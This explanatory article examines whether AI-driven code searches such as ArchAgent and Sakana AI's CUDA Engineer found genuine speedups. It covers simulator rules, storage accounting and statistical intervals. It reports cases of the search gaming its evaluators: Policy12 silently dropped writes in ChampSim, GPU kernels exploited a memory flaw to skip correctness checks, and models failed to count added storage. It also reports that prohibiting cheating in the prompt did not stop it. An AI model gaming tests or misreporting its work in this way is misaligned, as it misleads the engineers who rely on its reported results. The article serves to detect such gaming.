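# How to tell whether an AI code search has found a real performance gain

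## What does an AI code search do, and what does it report?

In an AI code search, a language model proposes versions of a program, an evaluator (test software) scores each one, and the model uses the high-scoring versions to propose new ones. The search produces a winning program and usually a figure for how much faster it is, in percent, than the best hand-written program. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025, and open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work similarly. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to open mathematical problems and to Google's own computing, including data-centre scheduling and the matrix-multiplication code used to train language models.

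In processor design, the reported gain over the best human design is often about one percent. Novikov and colleagues note that any improvement is valuable in code that runs repeatedly for a long time. But a fault in the evaluator, measurement error or luck can also produce a one percent gap, so the percentage alone can't show whether the gain is real.

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) from UC Berkeley, Google and Google DeepMind connected AlphaEvolve to a processor simulator called ChampSim. They let AlphaEvolve rewrite the rule for discarding data from a processor's cache.

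### The hardware and the simulator

Processors are much faster than main memory. *CACHEFORGE* (Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues, 2026) puts one trip to memory at hundreds of clock cycles. A cache is a small, fast store on the chip that holds copies of recently used data in fixed-size blocks called lines. Finding a line there is a hit, and having to go further for it is a miss. Most processors have several levels of cache, and ArchAgent worked on the last level before memory, which held 2 MiB for a single core.

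A full cache must evict an old line to make room for a new one, and the replacement policy is the rule for choosing which line to evict. The standard baseline is LRU ("least recently used"), which evicts the line that has gone unused the longest. LRU does badly when a program cycles through more data than the cache can hold, because it evicts each line shortly before the program needs it again. In 1966 Laszlo Belady described the ideal rule, which is to evict the line whose next use lies furthest in the future. No real processor can follow this rule, because it requires knowing the future. *Effective Mimicry of Belady's MIN Policy*, by Shah, Jain and Lin, describes Mockingjay, a policy that approximates Belady's rule by prediction. For each instruction that loads data, Mockingjay learns how long that data usually goes unused before its next use, and it evicts the line furthest from its predicted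 time of reuse. Mockingjay was the best human design when Gupta and colleagues began their work.

The same literature also discusses prefetchers and branch predictors. A prefetcher requests data before the program needs it. A branch predictor guesses which way the program will go at a conditional jump, so the processor can continue without waiting. Prefetching changes how much a replacement policy can gain, because it removes some misses but can also fill the cache with lines the program never uses. Researchers therefore usually report replacement results both with and without prefetching.

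*The Championship Simulator* (Gober, Chacon and colleagues, 2022) describes ChampSim, a trace-driven simulator that works in two stages. First, someone runs a real program with recording software attached. The recording, or trace, lists every instruction with its address, its branching behaviour, and the registers and memory locations it touches. The simulator then reads the trace instead of running the program and works out how many cycles a given processor design would need. Traces make results fast to obtain and easy to reproduce but slightly less accurate, mostly in how the operating system interacts with the program. Here, a workload is one trace, and a benchmark suite is a fixed collection of workloads.

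In ChampSim, a replacement policy is a small C++ module. Its main functions choose which block to evict when the cache needs room and update the policy's records after each access. Everything else in the simulated machine stays the same, so a change in speed must come from the module. However, the module can read more of the machine's internal state than real circuitry could. Gober and colleagues leave it to researchers and reviewers to judge whether anyone could build the design.

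Dimitrios Skarlatos argued in Computer Architecture Today's *Architecture & Systems are Changing* that processor design suits automated search because the field already had the shared benchmarks, simulators and agreed measures of speed that such a search needs.

### One turn of the loop

The search starts from a seed program. Gupta and colleagues tried simple seeds such as LRU, then settled on the source code of Mockingjay, because simulation is slow and starting from a strong program saves time. The incumbent, the best program kept so far, was therefore already the best human-written program when the search began, and the search only had to improve on it.

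Software then assembles a prompt for the language model. In ArchAgent, the prompt included instructions to work as an expert computer architect trying to win the Cache Replacement Championship, a contest for human designers. The goals were higher scores, logic that engineers could build in hardware, and no more than 48 KB of stored state. (The 2nd Cache Replacement Championship allowed contestants 32 KB per core, so the search had a looser budget.) The prompt also included earlier programs with their scores, descriptions of published policies, and notes on the simulator. The software randomly varied each prompt's wording and contents to get more varied ideas.

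The model returns a candidate, which is a new version of the program. ArchAgent used two Gemini models, a faster one to produce many candidates and a slower one for harder ideas. AlphaEvolve usually prompts the model to write its changes as a list of substitutions, each pairing an exact passage of the old code with its replacement.

The search then compiles and checks each candidate, dropping any that does not compile. ArchAgent also penalised or discarded overlong candidates, because programs with thousands of changed lines are hard to understand and build. It had no automatic check on storage, so the team relied on the prompt and on inspecting the final policies by hand. The follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), added a function that computes each candidate's storage and rejects any that exceeds the budget.

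A candidate that passes goes to the simulator. A full championship run covers one billion instructions per workload and can take more than 12 hours, so during the search ArchAgent simulated at most 100 million instructions per workload and capped the time at one hour. It kept the full runs for policies that already looked good.

The evaluator computes the selection score from these simulations, and the search uses that score to decide what to keep. The program and its score go into a database. AlphaEvolve's database can keep more than the current best program, since a mediocre one may contain an idea that proves useful later. It can keep separate populations that develop apart and mix occasionally, and it can keep the best program of each type (short and long ones, for instance). Gonzalez and colleagues traced the ancestry of one winning program and found that some of the steps leading to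 it had lowered the score. To start the next turn, the software draws a parent program and a few others from the database and builds a new prompt around them.

The number of turns varies widely. Gonzalez and colleagues counted over 12,000 candidates in a single search, and about half brought no improvement. Mhapsekar and colleagues generated 10,687 replacement policies. *Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 100 candidates per run.

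The score is the search's only measure of whether a cache policy is good. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the models, the database and the prompt software, while the customer has to build the evaluator, which produces the score. A Berkeley team that ran three such systems on ten research problems warned in SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In* that a flawed evaluator is the main cause of flawed solutions.

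### How many speeds become one score

The usual measure of processor speed in a simulator is instructions per cycle (IPC), the number of instructions completed divided by the number of clock cycles taken. The same stretch of trace always has the same number of instructions, so a higher IPC means fewer cycles and, at a given clock rate, less time.

The speedup on one workload is the IPC under the new policy divided by the IPC under LRU. To get a single figure for a set of *n* workloads, ArchAgent takes the geometric mean, the *n*-th root of the product of the speedups:

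$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathrm{IPC}_{\text{policy},\,i}}{\mathrm{IPC}_{\text{LRU},\,i}}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a policy leaves two workloads unchanged and speeds up a third by 10%, the speedups are 1.00, 1.00 and 1.10. Their product is 1.10, and the cube root of 1.10 is 1.032. The policy's geometric-mean speedup is therefore 3.2%, although no workload sped up by that amount.

If a paper reports two policies only against LRU, a reader can still compare them directly by dividing their geometric mean speedups, which would not work with ordinary averages. For example, if one policy scores 1.080 and another scores 1.070 on the same workloads, the geometric mean of the first policy's speedups over the second is exactly 1.080 divided by 1.070, because LRU cancels out.

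### What ArchAgent reported

After 18 days the search produced Policy31, which keeps Mockingjay's reuse prediction and adds several mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues tested it on 19 workloads from the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmark suite, choosing those that put pressure on the cache (more than one last-level miss per thousand instructions under LRU). With prefetching on, Policy31 ran 8.0% faster than LRU and Mockingjay ran 7.0% faster. With prefetching off, the figures were 12.2% and 11.4%. All four figures come from the long billion-instruction runs, but on the same workloads used for the selection score.

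The gain over Mockingjay can be given as a difference or as a ratio. The difference between 8.0% and 7.0% is 1.0 percentage point, while the ratio 1.080 / 1.070 is 1.0093, a gain of 0.9%. In general, if the new design gains *a* over the baseline and the old one gains *b*, the difference in points is *a* − *b* and the relative gain is (*a* − *b*) / (1 + *b*). The ratio is the better measure of how much faster the new design is than the old one. The paper's headline figures do not all match the same measure. Its 0.9% for SPEC matches the ratio, but its 5.3% for a second policy, which the search evolved for Google's data-centre traces, matches the difference in points. That policy gained 8.2% over LRU, and the best earlier design, SHiP, gained 2.9%.

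| Comparison | New policy over LRU | Best earlier design over LRU | Difference in points | Gain as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC 2006, prefetching on | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| SPEC 2006, prefetching off | 12.2% | 11.4% | 0.8 | 0.7% |
| Google traces, prefetching on | 8.2% | 2.9% | 5.3 | 5.2% |

The error is harmless here because it changes a 5% gain by only 0.1 percentage points. On a claimed gain of 0.9%, an error of that size would be a ninth of the result. The difference between percentage points and percent also grows with the older design's lead over the baseline. If the older design beats LRU by 50% and the new one beats it by 60%, the lead has grown by ten percentage points, but the new design is only 6.7% better than the older one.

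Percentage gains over LRU are also hard to compare between papers. With prefetching off, Mockingjay's lead over LRU is 11.4% in the ArchAgent tests but 5.7% in the tests of Shah and colleagues, who used a broader mix of programs. The figures of Kypriotis and colleagues, from 213 traces on a differently configured machine, imply a lead of roughly 2.8%. A percentage is therefore meaningful only with its baseline, workloads and machine settings. Later accounts of a result tend to omit much of this information. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress post for a general audience, described the cache work as taking two days of search, compared with months of human effort, but gave no percentage, baseline or benchmark.

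### Is 0.9% a lot?

Policy31's margins over Mockingjay, 0.9% and 0.7%, are slightly smaller than usual for the field. Gupta and colleagues say that a new replacement policy typically beats the previous best by 1 to 3% on a single core, and that these margins are shrinking. On memory-intensive SPEC 2006 workloads, Mockingjay had beaten Hawkeye, a leading policy from 2016, by 1.2% with prefetching and 1.6% without.

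Some margins between human-designed policies are smaller, however. *Hawkeye*, Jain and Lin's entry for the 2017 championship, reported that without prefetching it gained 4.5% over LRU, compared with 3.4% for SHiP. With prefetching, the gains were 2.25% and 2.09%, a lead of 0.16 percentage points. A search may therefore have found a real gain even if its lead is under one percent, but small errors matter at that size.

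There may also be little improvement left to find. In Shah and colleagues' single-core tests without prefetching, Mockingjay's 5.7% gain over LRU came close to the 6.0% of Belady's ideal rule. Belady's rule minimises the number of misses, but, as Mhapsekar and colleagues stress, some misses delay the processor far more than others. A policy that protects the lines whose misses cause the longest delays could therefore, in principle, run faster than Belady's. Even so, a large reported gain in this area would be surprising.

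Other searches in ChampSim have produced figures of similar size. Kypriotis and colleagues report a replacement policy 1.4% faster than Mockingjay on one core. Gonzalez and colleagues report a set of prefetchers 0.3% faster than the human winner of the 2026 prefetching championship. Mhapsekar and colleagues report a larger figure, 2.71%, but they measured it against Hawkeye, not Mockingjay.

One common worry about such comparisons, that the researchers ran the rival design badly, carries less weight for ArchAgent than it usually would. Akanksha Jain helped to design both Hawkeye and Mockingjay, and she is the second author of the ArchAgent paper. Plenty of other explanations remain, and a check has to exclude each of them before the figure counts as evidence of a better design that the search deserves credit for:

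- The candidate may have exploited a fault in the simulator or broken a rule, so that no real processor could reproduce its speed.
- Measurement error alone may often produce a gap of this size between two equally good programs.
- The top score among thousands of candidates is likely to be partly a lucky one, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse.
- The program may have become fitted to the workloads used in the search and may lose its lead on others of the same kind.
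- One or two workloads may supply the whole average while the rest stand still or slow down.
- The gain may hold across one benchmark suite and disappear on programs of a different sort.
- The mechanism that gets the credit may do very little, with the speed coming from some other change in the same program or from several changes acting together.
- A far simpler method, such as tuning the constants in the seed program, might have reached the same score.

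## Did the candidate break the simulator's rules?

ChampSim will report a speed for almost any replacement policy that compiles, including one that no engineer could build. This rarely mattered with human designers, who know what a cache has to do and would fix a policy that lost data. The simulator's developers therefore had little reason to slow it down with checks for such mistakes. But a code search keeps any program that raises the score, even one that does so by losing data, and builds its next candidates from that program.

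### Policy12 and the vanishing writes

An early ArchAgent run produced Policy12, which appeared to beat Mockingjay on the SPEC 2006 workloads by 3% with prefetching off and 4% with prefetching on. Those margins were roughly four times the ones Policy31 later achieved. Gupta and colleagues found that the gain was false, and call this kind of event a "simulator escape".

Policy12 exploited a feature called bypassing, which lets a policy leave an incoming line out of the cache if the line looks unlikely to be useful again. This is safe for a line that the processor is reading from memory, because the processor still receives the data and memory still holds a copy. Policy31 also bypasses lines.

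When a program changes data, the new value at first exists only in the small caches nearest the core. As those fill up, they push the changed line down to the last-level cache, which normally holds it for a while before sending it to memory. Until then, memory has only the old value, so a last-level cache that doesn't store the changed line must send it straight to memory. ChampSim has no code for doing that, so when Policy12 bypassed a write, the line disappeared from the simulated machine.

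This raised IPC in two ways. The cache did not have to evict a useful line to make room, and memory had one fewer write to handle, which left more time for the reads that the processor was waiting for. The second effect can be large. *BARD* (2025) describes a cache policy that improved performance by 4.3% on average just by changing which modified lines go to memory and when, so that the memory chips can handle more writes in parallel. Policy12 skipped some writes altogether, so the missing writes could plausibly account for most of its 3 to 4% gain.

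ChampSim's code contained a rule against bypassing writes, in the form of an assertion, which is a line that halts the program if a stated condition is false. But the compiler removes that assertion when it builds ChampSim with optimisations on. ArchAgent needed the optimised build because its simulations were already slow, so the program that produced the scores did not check for bypassed writes.

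### Why the lost data caused no errors

On a real machine, Policy12 would have failed quickly. The program would have read an old value where it had stored a new one, then computed a wrong answer or crashed. Neither can happen in ChampSim, because a trace lists the addresses the program touched but not the values stored there, so there is no output to check. When the simulated processor later reads a lost line, ChampSim only calculates how long the memory access takes. Every branch goes the way it went in the recording, and the number of instructions is fixed in advance.

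Counting writes would probably have detected the fault even with the assertion gone, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that nothing else could have. A modified line that enters the last-level cache must overwrite an older copy there, stay until the run ends, or be written back to memory. If more modified lines enter than these three outcomes account for, the policy is losing data. The count can be done without data values, and it would also catch ways of losing writes that the assertion does not cover.

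The size of the gain was also a warning, since new policies usually win by 1 to 3%. But a policy that lost only a quarter as many writes might have shown a gain of about 1%, which is within that range. A winner with an ordinary gain therefore still needs the check, and a policy that bypasses lines, as Policy31 does, needs a run with the assertion switched on.

### GPU code, where there is an output to check

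The best-documented case outside processor design gives little support for the idea that false gains are rarer when the evaluator can compare each candidate's output with a known correct answer. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a code search that writes kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and its evaluator checked each kernel's output against PyTorch's.

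Sakana AI soon issued a correction, which now appears at the top of a news article about the launch, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's developers, lists common exploits. In one, the kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads the result from memory that already holds the right answer, so the kernel passes with a very short runtime.

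The company said it had closed many of these loopholes and would revise its results. In September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described a new version of the search. It reached an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when the team excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. This correction is crude, since some of the gains on the excluded tasks may have been real. Individual fake speedups had reached 50 to 120 times. Some of the flawed tasks had outputs so small that rounding error could swamp them, or outputs that hardly varied between tests. Others compared the kernel with needlessly slow PyTorch code.

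The team also built a new test harness, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel on several input configurations and starting states, whereas KernelBench used a single configuration. It also measures running time in more than one way and records what the GPU did. Before a kernel reaches a GPU, language models read it and predict whether it is faulty. On small balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, these verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. Lange and colleagues use them only to filter candidates, and a kernel that passes still has to run correctly on the hardware.

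In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) calculated the shortest time in which the GPU could finish each task, based on the task's arithmetic and data movement. They rejected any kernel that beat this limit by more than 10%. This check caught few fake kernels, because most were not fast enough to break the limit. A language model that reviewed the code caught many more, including kernels that skipped a required step or returned a stored constant. In one configuration, the geometric-mean speedup over PyTorch was 2.85 times with all the filters on and 5.34 times without them.

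The same team reviewed Sakana AI's published kernels and found an acceptable one for 52 of the 57 tasks that had any correct kernel. On those 52 tasks, the geometric-mean speedup was 1.13x, according to Sakana AI's own timings.

Two of NVIDIA's findings probably apply to processor searches too. First, once one attempt had found an exploit, later attempts tended to inherit it, so a single exploit can contaminate much of a search. Second, telling the model not to cheat did not reliably prevent cheating. When Hari and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with an explicit prohibition in the prompt, the number of attempts flagged for gaming rose from 50 to 95 in one configuration. Each version was run only once, so the rise could be chance, but the prohibition clearly did not stop the gaming.

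A physical limit would help even less with caches. A cache that never missed would give a true upper limit on speed, but that limit is so far above any real policy's speed that Policy12 would have passed a check against it.

### Storage that the score leaves out

A candidate can also follow every rule in the simulator's code and outperform another policy by using more hardware. A replacement policy needs its own storage for counters and prediction tables. On a real chip, that storage takes up area that the designers could have used for a larger cache, but ChampSim doesn't account for that area.

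The searches that Kypriotis and colleagues ran with Agentic Architect also did not penalize storage. Their score for cache policies rewarded IPC and penalized cache misses, but had no term for storage. Their count of the resulting sizes is below. The gains are ratios measured on 11 SPEC traces, so the 0.6% for cache replacement is a separate measurement from the 1.4% mentioned earlier.

| Component | Seed program | Best published design | Evolved design | Evolved design's gain over its seed |
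|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | Mockingjay, 168 KB | Mockingjay, 168 KB | 783 KB | 0.6% |
| Prefetching | VA/AMPM Lite, 3 KB | Berti, 103 KB | 87 KB | 10.7% |
| Branch prediction | Hashed Perceptron, 64 KB | Hashed Perceptron, 64 KB | 128 KB | 1.4% |

The evolved cache policy keeps 783 KB of records to manage a 2 MB cache, which is 38% of the cache's size and 615 KB more than Mockingjay uses. That extra storage could instead make the cache about a quarter larger, even after allowing for the address labels and records that the additional lines would need. A chip designer would therefore want to see the evolved policy compared with Mockingjay running a larger cache. Two other fair tests would be to enlarge Mockingjay's tables to 783 KB or to shrink the evolved policy's tables to 168 KB. If the 0.6% gain disappears in these tests, it came from the extra storage and not from the new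 logic. Kypriotis and colleagues acknowledge that Mockingjay delivers more performance per byte, and they suggest making storage part of the objective in future searches.

The same question applies to ArchAgent on a smaller scale, because its storage limit was looser than the championship's. Policy31's 0.9% margin over Mockingjay is fair only if Mockingjay was also allowed 48 KB.

The evolved prefetcher is faster than Berti, but its size advantage depends on how storage is counted. Gonzalez and colleagues also started from Berti, added two new pattern trackers and a mechanism to choose between them, and fitted everything into 31.1 KB, so it is hard to see how Berti alone could need 103 KB. Mockingjay's 168 KB is similarly puzzling, because ArchAgent started from Mockingjay's code under a 48 KB limit. The designs may have had different settings, but a good part of the gap probably comes from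 counting the variables in a C++ program instead of the bits a circuit would need.

Policy31 adds a two-bit usage counter for every line in the cache. A 2 MiB cache with the usual 64-byte lines has 32,768 lines, so the counters need 8 KB in hardware. They also take up 8 KB in the simulator, because the code packs four into each byte. If the model had stored each counter as an ordinary 32-bit integer, they would have taken up 128 KB in the simulator but still needed only 8 KB in hardware. A comparison at equal storage therefore needs one counting rule for both designs. If a trimmed Berti fits in about 30 KB, then 87 KB may be too much for the evolved prefetcher, unless it shrinks just as far under the same rule.

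ArchAgent limited the length of the code, but that is a poor substitute for counting storage, because a single line of C++ can declare a very large table. In Agentic Architect, the cache policy's code grew by a factor of only 1.3 from its seed, while its storage grew by a factor of 4.7.

### A size check that the model writes

ArchAgent's prompt included a warning that exceeding the storage limit would lead to disqualification, but the models still sometimes failed to follow instructions. In ArchAgent v2, Gonzalez and colleagues gave each prefetcher its own size function so that the evaluator could enforce the limits itself. They wrote the first versions of these functions from the published descriptions of the seed programs. The limits, taken from the prefetching championship, were 32 KB, 128 KB and 256 KB for the three cache levels.

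When the model adds a table to a prefetcher, it must also add the table's size to the function. The prompt has a rule for variables wider than the hardware they represent. If a 64-bit variable stands for a 3-bit counter, the code must clear the other 61 bits at every write, and the function may then count it as three bits.

The weakness is that the model reports its own design's storage. If it adds a table without updating the size function, the extra storage isn't counted. If that storage raises the score, the search will favour the candidate, whether or not the omission was deliberate. The team used language models as judges, outside the search, to check that the size functions matched the designs, and checked the final design by hand. The judges can make mistakes too, as the accuracy of Sakana AI's verifiers suggests, so most of the assurance comes from the manual check.

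The final sizes were 31.1, 110.0 and 230.3 KB, all within the limits, and readers can check most of the arithmetic from the published breakdown. The largest table has 32,768 entries of 38 bits each, which comes to the stated 152 KB. But the dimensions given for the main table at the second level are 5 features, 18 actions and 16 bits, which multiply to 180 bytes, while the stated size is 99 KB. The breakdown presumably leaves out the number of entries, and readers cannot confirm the total without it.

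A stricter evaluator could allocate the storage itself instead of relying on the policy to report how much it uses. The policy would request tables of a stated width and length and couldn't store information anywhere else, so the evaluator could always calculate the total.

### Moving closer to the hardware

The remedy for faults like Policy12's that adds the least computing time is to rerun only the best candidates in a build with assertions on. But if this check comes at the end of an 18-day search, most of the surviving programs may already share the exploit. It would be better to turn the most important assertions into ordinary checks that remain in the optimised build. The one that Policy12 violated should need only a quick test each time a line reaches the cache. Both methods catch only faults that somebody anticipated.

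A second simulator, written independently, is unlikely to have the same bug, so a gain that collapses there is suspect. But someone has to rewrite the policy for the new simulator, and the two will model the processor somewhat differently, which alone could shrink or erase a real gain of 1%. The second simulator may also miss the same faults as the first. If it also reads traces, or keeps the program's data separate from its model of the cache, a lost write will cause no errors there either.

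Both simulators would probably also ignore the time a policy needs for its own calculations. ChampSim adds no delay for them, however long they are. When Kypriotis and colleagues named advanced techniques in their prompts, the models often wrote code that did a great deal of work on every cache access, and 61% of the cache-policy evaluations ran out of time. The time limit kept the search moving, but it measured how long the code took on a server rather than the delay in a circuit. A circuit can do many simple comparisons at once that a server does one by one, but it may not have time for a long chain of dependent steps that a server finishes easily.

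Gupta and colleagues recommend simulating the hardware design itself. Engineers describe a chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the circuit's storage and logic. A cache written in RTL holds real data, so a lost write would corrupt the program using it. Chip-design tools can also estimate from RTL how much area and power the policy needs and how fast the clock can run. Simulating RTL in software is slow, but FireSim speeds it up by running the design on reprogrammable chips.

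For now this is more practical for one winner than for the thousands of candidates in a search, because someone first has to translate the policy from C++ into RTL. The translator has to decide details that the C++ left open, such as how many tables the circuit can read in one cycle. If the resulting circuit is slower than the policy that the search scored, the circuit's speed is the one to report.

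## Is the gain larger than the measurement error?

A policy can obey every rule and still owe its lead to measurement error. Policy31 beat Mockingjay by 0.9% on 19 workloads, but an equally reasonable set of measurements might have given 0.3%, or put Mockingjay ahead. Four kinds of error can move such a figure:

- On a real machine, the same program takes a slightly different time on each run, because of interrupts, competing memory traffic and the operating system's scheduling.
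- Some programs use random numbers, so their score depends on the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence). Training a neural network is the usual example.
- Simulators are too slow to run whole programs, so researchers simulate a slice, and another slice might give a different speedup.
- Researchers also choose the workloads, and 19 other programs would give another average.

### What exact repetition removes

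ChampSim has no timing noise, because it counts simulated cycles, which nothing on the host computer can change. It also has no seed noise as long as every random choice uses a fixed seed. Two runs of the same policy on the same trace should then give identical cycle counts, which anyone with the code can check. But both runs use the same slice and workloads, so repeating a run doesn't measure the error that comes from choosing them, and it will exactly reproduce a gain that depends on an accident of the set-up.

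*Variability in Architectural Simulations of Multi-threaded Workloads* (Alameldeen and Wood, 2003) showed that a simulator can mislead even when its runs repeat exactly. Alameldeen and Wood simulated a 16-processor database server, added a random delay of 0 to 4 nanoseconds to each miss in the second-level cache, and ran each design 20 times with different delays. A cache with four possible places for each line was slightly faster on average than one with two. But when they compared every possible pair of single runs, the design that was slower on average came out faster 31% of the time. Tiny delays changed which thread the operating system ran next or which one got a lock first, and after that the runs diverged. In another test, with no random delays, the server ran 7% faster with 84-nanosecond memory than with 81-nanosecond memory.

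Runs can't diverge like this on a single-core trace, because the trace fixes the order of the instructions. Divergence matters more for ArchAgent's result on Google's data-centre traces, which come from multithreaded programs running on four cores. On a real machine, a better cache policy would change the order in which threads reach their locks. Gober and colleagues explain that cores in ChampSim affect each other only by competing for shared caches. The 5% gain on those traces therefore doesn't account for variation in thread order.

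A repeatable result can also depend on details that few people would think to report. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) measured how much a more aggressive compiler setting (O3 instead of O2) sped up 12 programs from SPEC CPU 2006. They varied only the order in which the linker joined each program's files, or the amount of unused text in the system's environment variables. Both change where code and data sit in memory. Depending on the link order, the program perlbench ran between 0.92 and 1.10 times as fast under O3 as under O2. Repeated runs of each set-up agreed closely, so repetition would not have exposed the problem. Even the average speedup over all 12 programs varied by 7% across 66 set-ups. The effect also appeared in a simulator, where the same ratio ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 for one program.

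ChampSim tests are less exposed to this than compiler tests. O2 and O3 produce different code with different layouts, whereas two cache policies run on the same trace, so much of the effect cancels, though some probably remains. Mockingjay predicts from the address of the instruction that loads the data. Predictors of this kind usually let several instructions share a table entry, where they interfere with each other's predictions. A different link order would change which instructions share an entry, and that might hurt one policy more than the other.

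Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend varying the set-up and averaging the results. For perlbench, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and estimated the speedup from O3 at 0.7%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. So they could measure an effect below one percent, but they needed 484 set-ups for a single program.

Researchers can do something similar with less work in ChampSim. Its traces contain only the program's virtual addresses, so the simulator assigns each page of data to an arbitrary place in physical memory. This placement normally affects which lines compete for the same part of the last-level cache. Researchers could run both policies under ten different assignments and record the ratio of their speeds each time. The spread of those ratios would show how much the result varies for reasons unrelated to either design.

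### Which slice, and how long?

One of ArchAgent's workloads is called calculix_2670B, apparently because the slice starts 2,670 billion instructions into the program. If so, a run of one billion instructions covers less than 0.04% of calculix.

The slices come from a method called SimPoint. It divides a program's execution into intervals of equal length and counts how often each block of code runs in each interval. It then groups intervals with similar counts, picks the most typical interval from each group, and weights it by the group's size. The assumption is that a program performs similarly whenever it runs the same code, so a few intervals can represent the rest.

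This seems to work well for single-threaded programs. Carlson, Heirman and Eeckhout write in *Sampled Simulation of Multi-Threaded Applications* that earlier sampling methods predicted the running time of such programs accurately, but are unsuitable for multithreaded programs in general. A comparison of two policies, however, depends on the ratio of their speeds. If a slice overstates both speeds by 3%, the ratio is still correct, but if it overstates one by 3% and the other by 2%, it creates a false gain of about 1%.

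SimPoint could plausibly make this kind of error with caches. A loop may work through a small array at one point in a program and a very large one later. SimPoint would group the two intervals together because they run the same code, but the replacement policy may matter only for the large array. Simulating several slices of each program would directly test whether the ratio between the two policies holds.

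The choice of slice can change the result substantially even when there is no other noise. For one Java server benchmark, Alameldeen and Wood found almost no variation between runs that began at the same point, but moving the starting point changed the average time per transaction by more than 36%. That figure is for the speed of a single design. The ratio between two designs would normally change much less, but even a small change could be as large as a 0.9% gain.

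The length of the slice also matters. Gupta and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that some results from ArchAgent's short search runs did not carry over to the billion-instruction runs.

At one miss per thousand instructions, the lowest rate the team accepted, a search run of 100 million instructions produces about 100,000 misses. That is enough to replace the cache's 32,768 lines about three times, compared with 30 times in a billion-instruction run. A policy that learns quickly but settles on mediocre predictions could therefore outperform other policies in the shorter run but fall behind them in the longer one.

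Policy31's 0.9% gain comes from the long runs, so this problem doesn't affect it much. The gain on the Google traces is more likely to be affected. The winning policy there, Policy62, evolved on runs of 20 million instructions, and the team validated it on only 75 million, with a cache four times as large. According to Gupta and colleagues, Policy62 learns much faster than SHiP because it updates its predictions at every access, while SHiP typically waits until a line leaves the cache. Fast learning may be a real advantage in data-centre programs, which switch between threads often. But a short test would exaggerate this advantage, so the comparison would be worth repeating over a billion instructions.

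### An interval from paired speedups

When the simulator repeats exactly, researchers can still estimate error from the way the gain varies between workloads. The right method is a paired comparison, which compares the two designs on each workload before averaging. For each workload *i*, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two speeds:

$$d_i = \ln\left(\frac{\mathrm{IPC}_{\text{new},\,i}}{\mathrm{IPC}_{\text{old},\,i}}\right)$$

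Then compute the mean $\bar d$ of these *n* values and their standard deviation *s*. The standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and equals 2.10 for 19 workloads. Logarithms suit this purpose because the exponential of $\bar d$ is exactly the geometric-mean speedup of the new design over the old one. For small gains they also read almost like percentages: a log ratio of 0.01 is a gain of about 1%.

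Pairing results by workload matters because workloads differ far more from each other than the policies do. Suppose one policy beats LRU by 2%, 10% and 31% on three workloads, and another beats it by 1%, 9% and 30%. Each set of gains has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so separate error bars for the two policies would overlap almost completely. The ratios of the first policy's performance to the second's on each workload are 1.010, 1.009 and 1.008, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Readers therefore can't tell which policy is better from a chart that shows each policy's average gain over LRU with its own error bar.

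For Policy31 with prefetching on, $\bar d$ is 0.0093. The width of the interval depends on how much the 19 ratios differ from each other:

| Standard deviation of the 19 log ratios | 95% interval for the gain over Mockingjay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| 1.0 point | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| 1.9 points | 0.0% to 1.9% |
| 3.0 points | −0.5% to 2.4% |

The interval includes zero once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.9 points. With prefetching off, the gain is 0.7% and the limit is about 1.5 points. For the cache policy from Agentic Architect, which gained 0.6% over Mockingjay on 11 traces, the limit is 0.9 points.

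Gupta and colleagues plot the speedup over LRU for each workload and report no significant outliers, but they don't give an interval or the spread of the paired ratios. Another of their results suggests that a spread of 1.9 points is possible. A version of Policy31 with its constants tuned separately for each workload beat Mockingjay by about 2.4% on average and by 8.1% on one workload, mcf_46B. Even if the other 18 workloads had all gained the same amount, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3 points. Tuning each workload separately probably increases the spread, so Policy31 itself may have had less, but 1.9 points would still not be extreme. The team could settle the question by publishing both policies' speedups for each of the 19 workloads.

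A reader who has only a bar chart can count how many workloads each policy wins. If the two policies were equally good and each workload were a coin toss, a split of 15 to 4 or wider, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time, and a split of 14 to 5 or wider about 6% of the time. The count ignores the size of the gains, so it is a weaker test than the interval, but it doesn't require exact values.

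The interval also partly covers error from the choice of slice. If each program contributes one slice, its ratio includes that slice's error, and errors that differ between programs widen the interval. An error that pushes every workload's ratio in the same direction, such as short runs favouring fast learners, moves the whole interval without changing its width. Adding more slices of the same 19 programs reduces the slice error but doesn't add workloads, so researchers should average the slices within each program before computing the interval. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many programs.

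### What the interval means for hand-picked workloads

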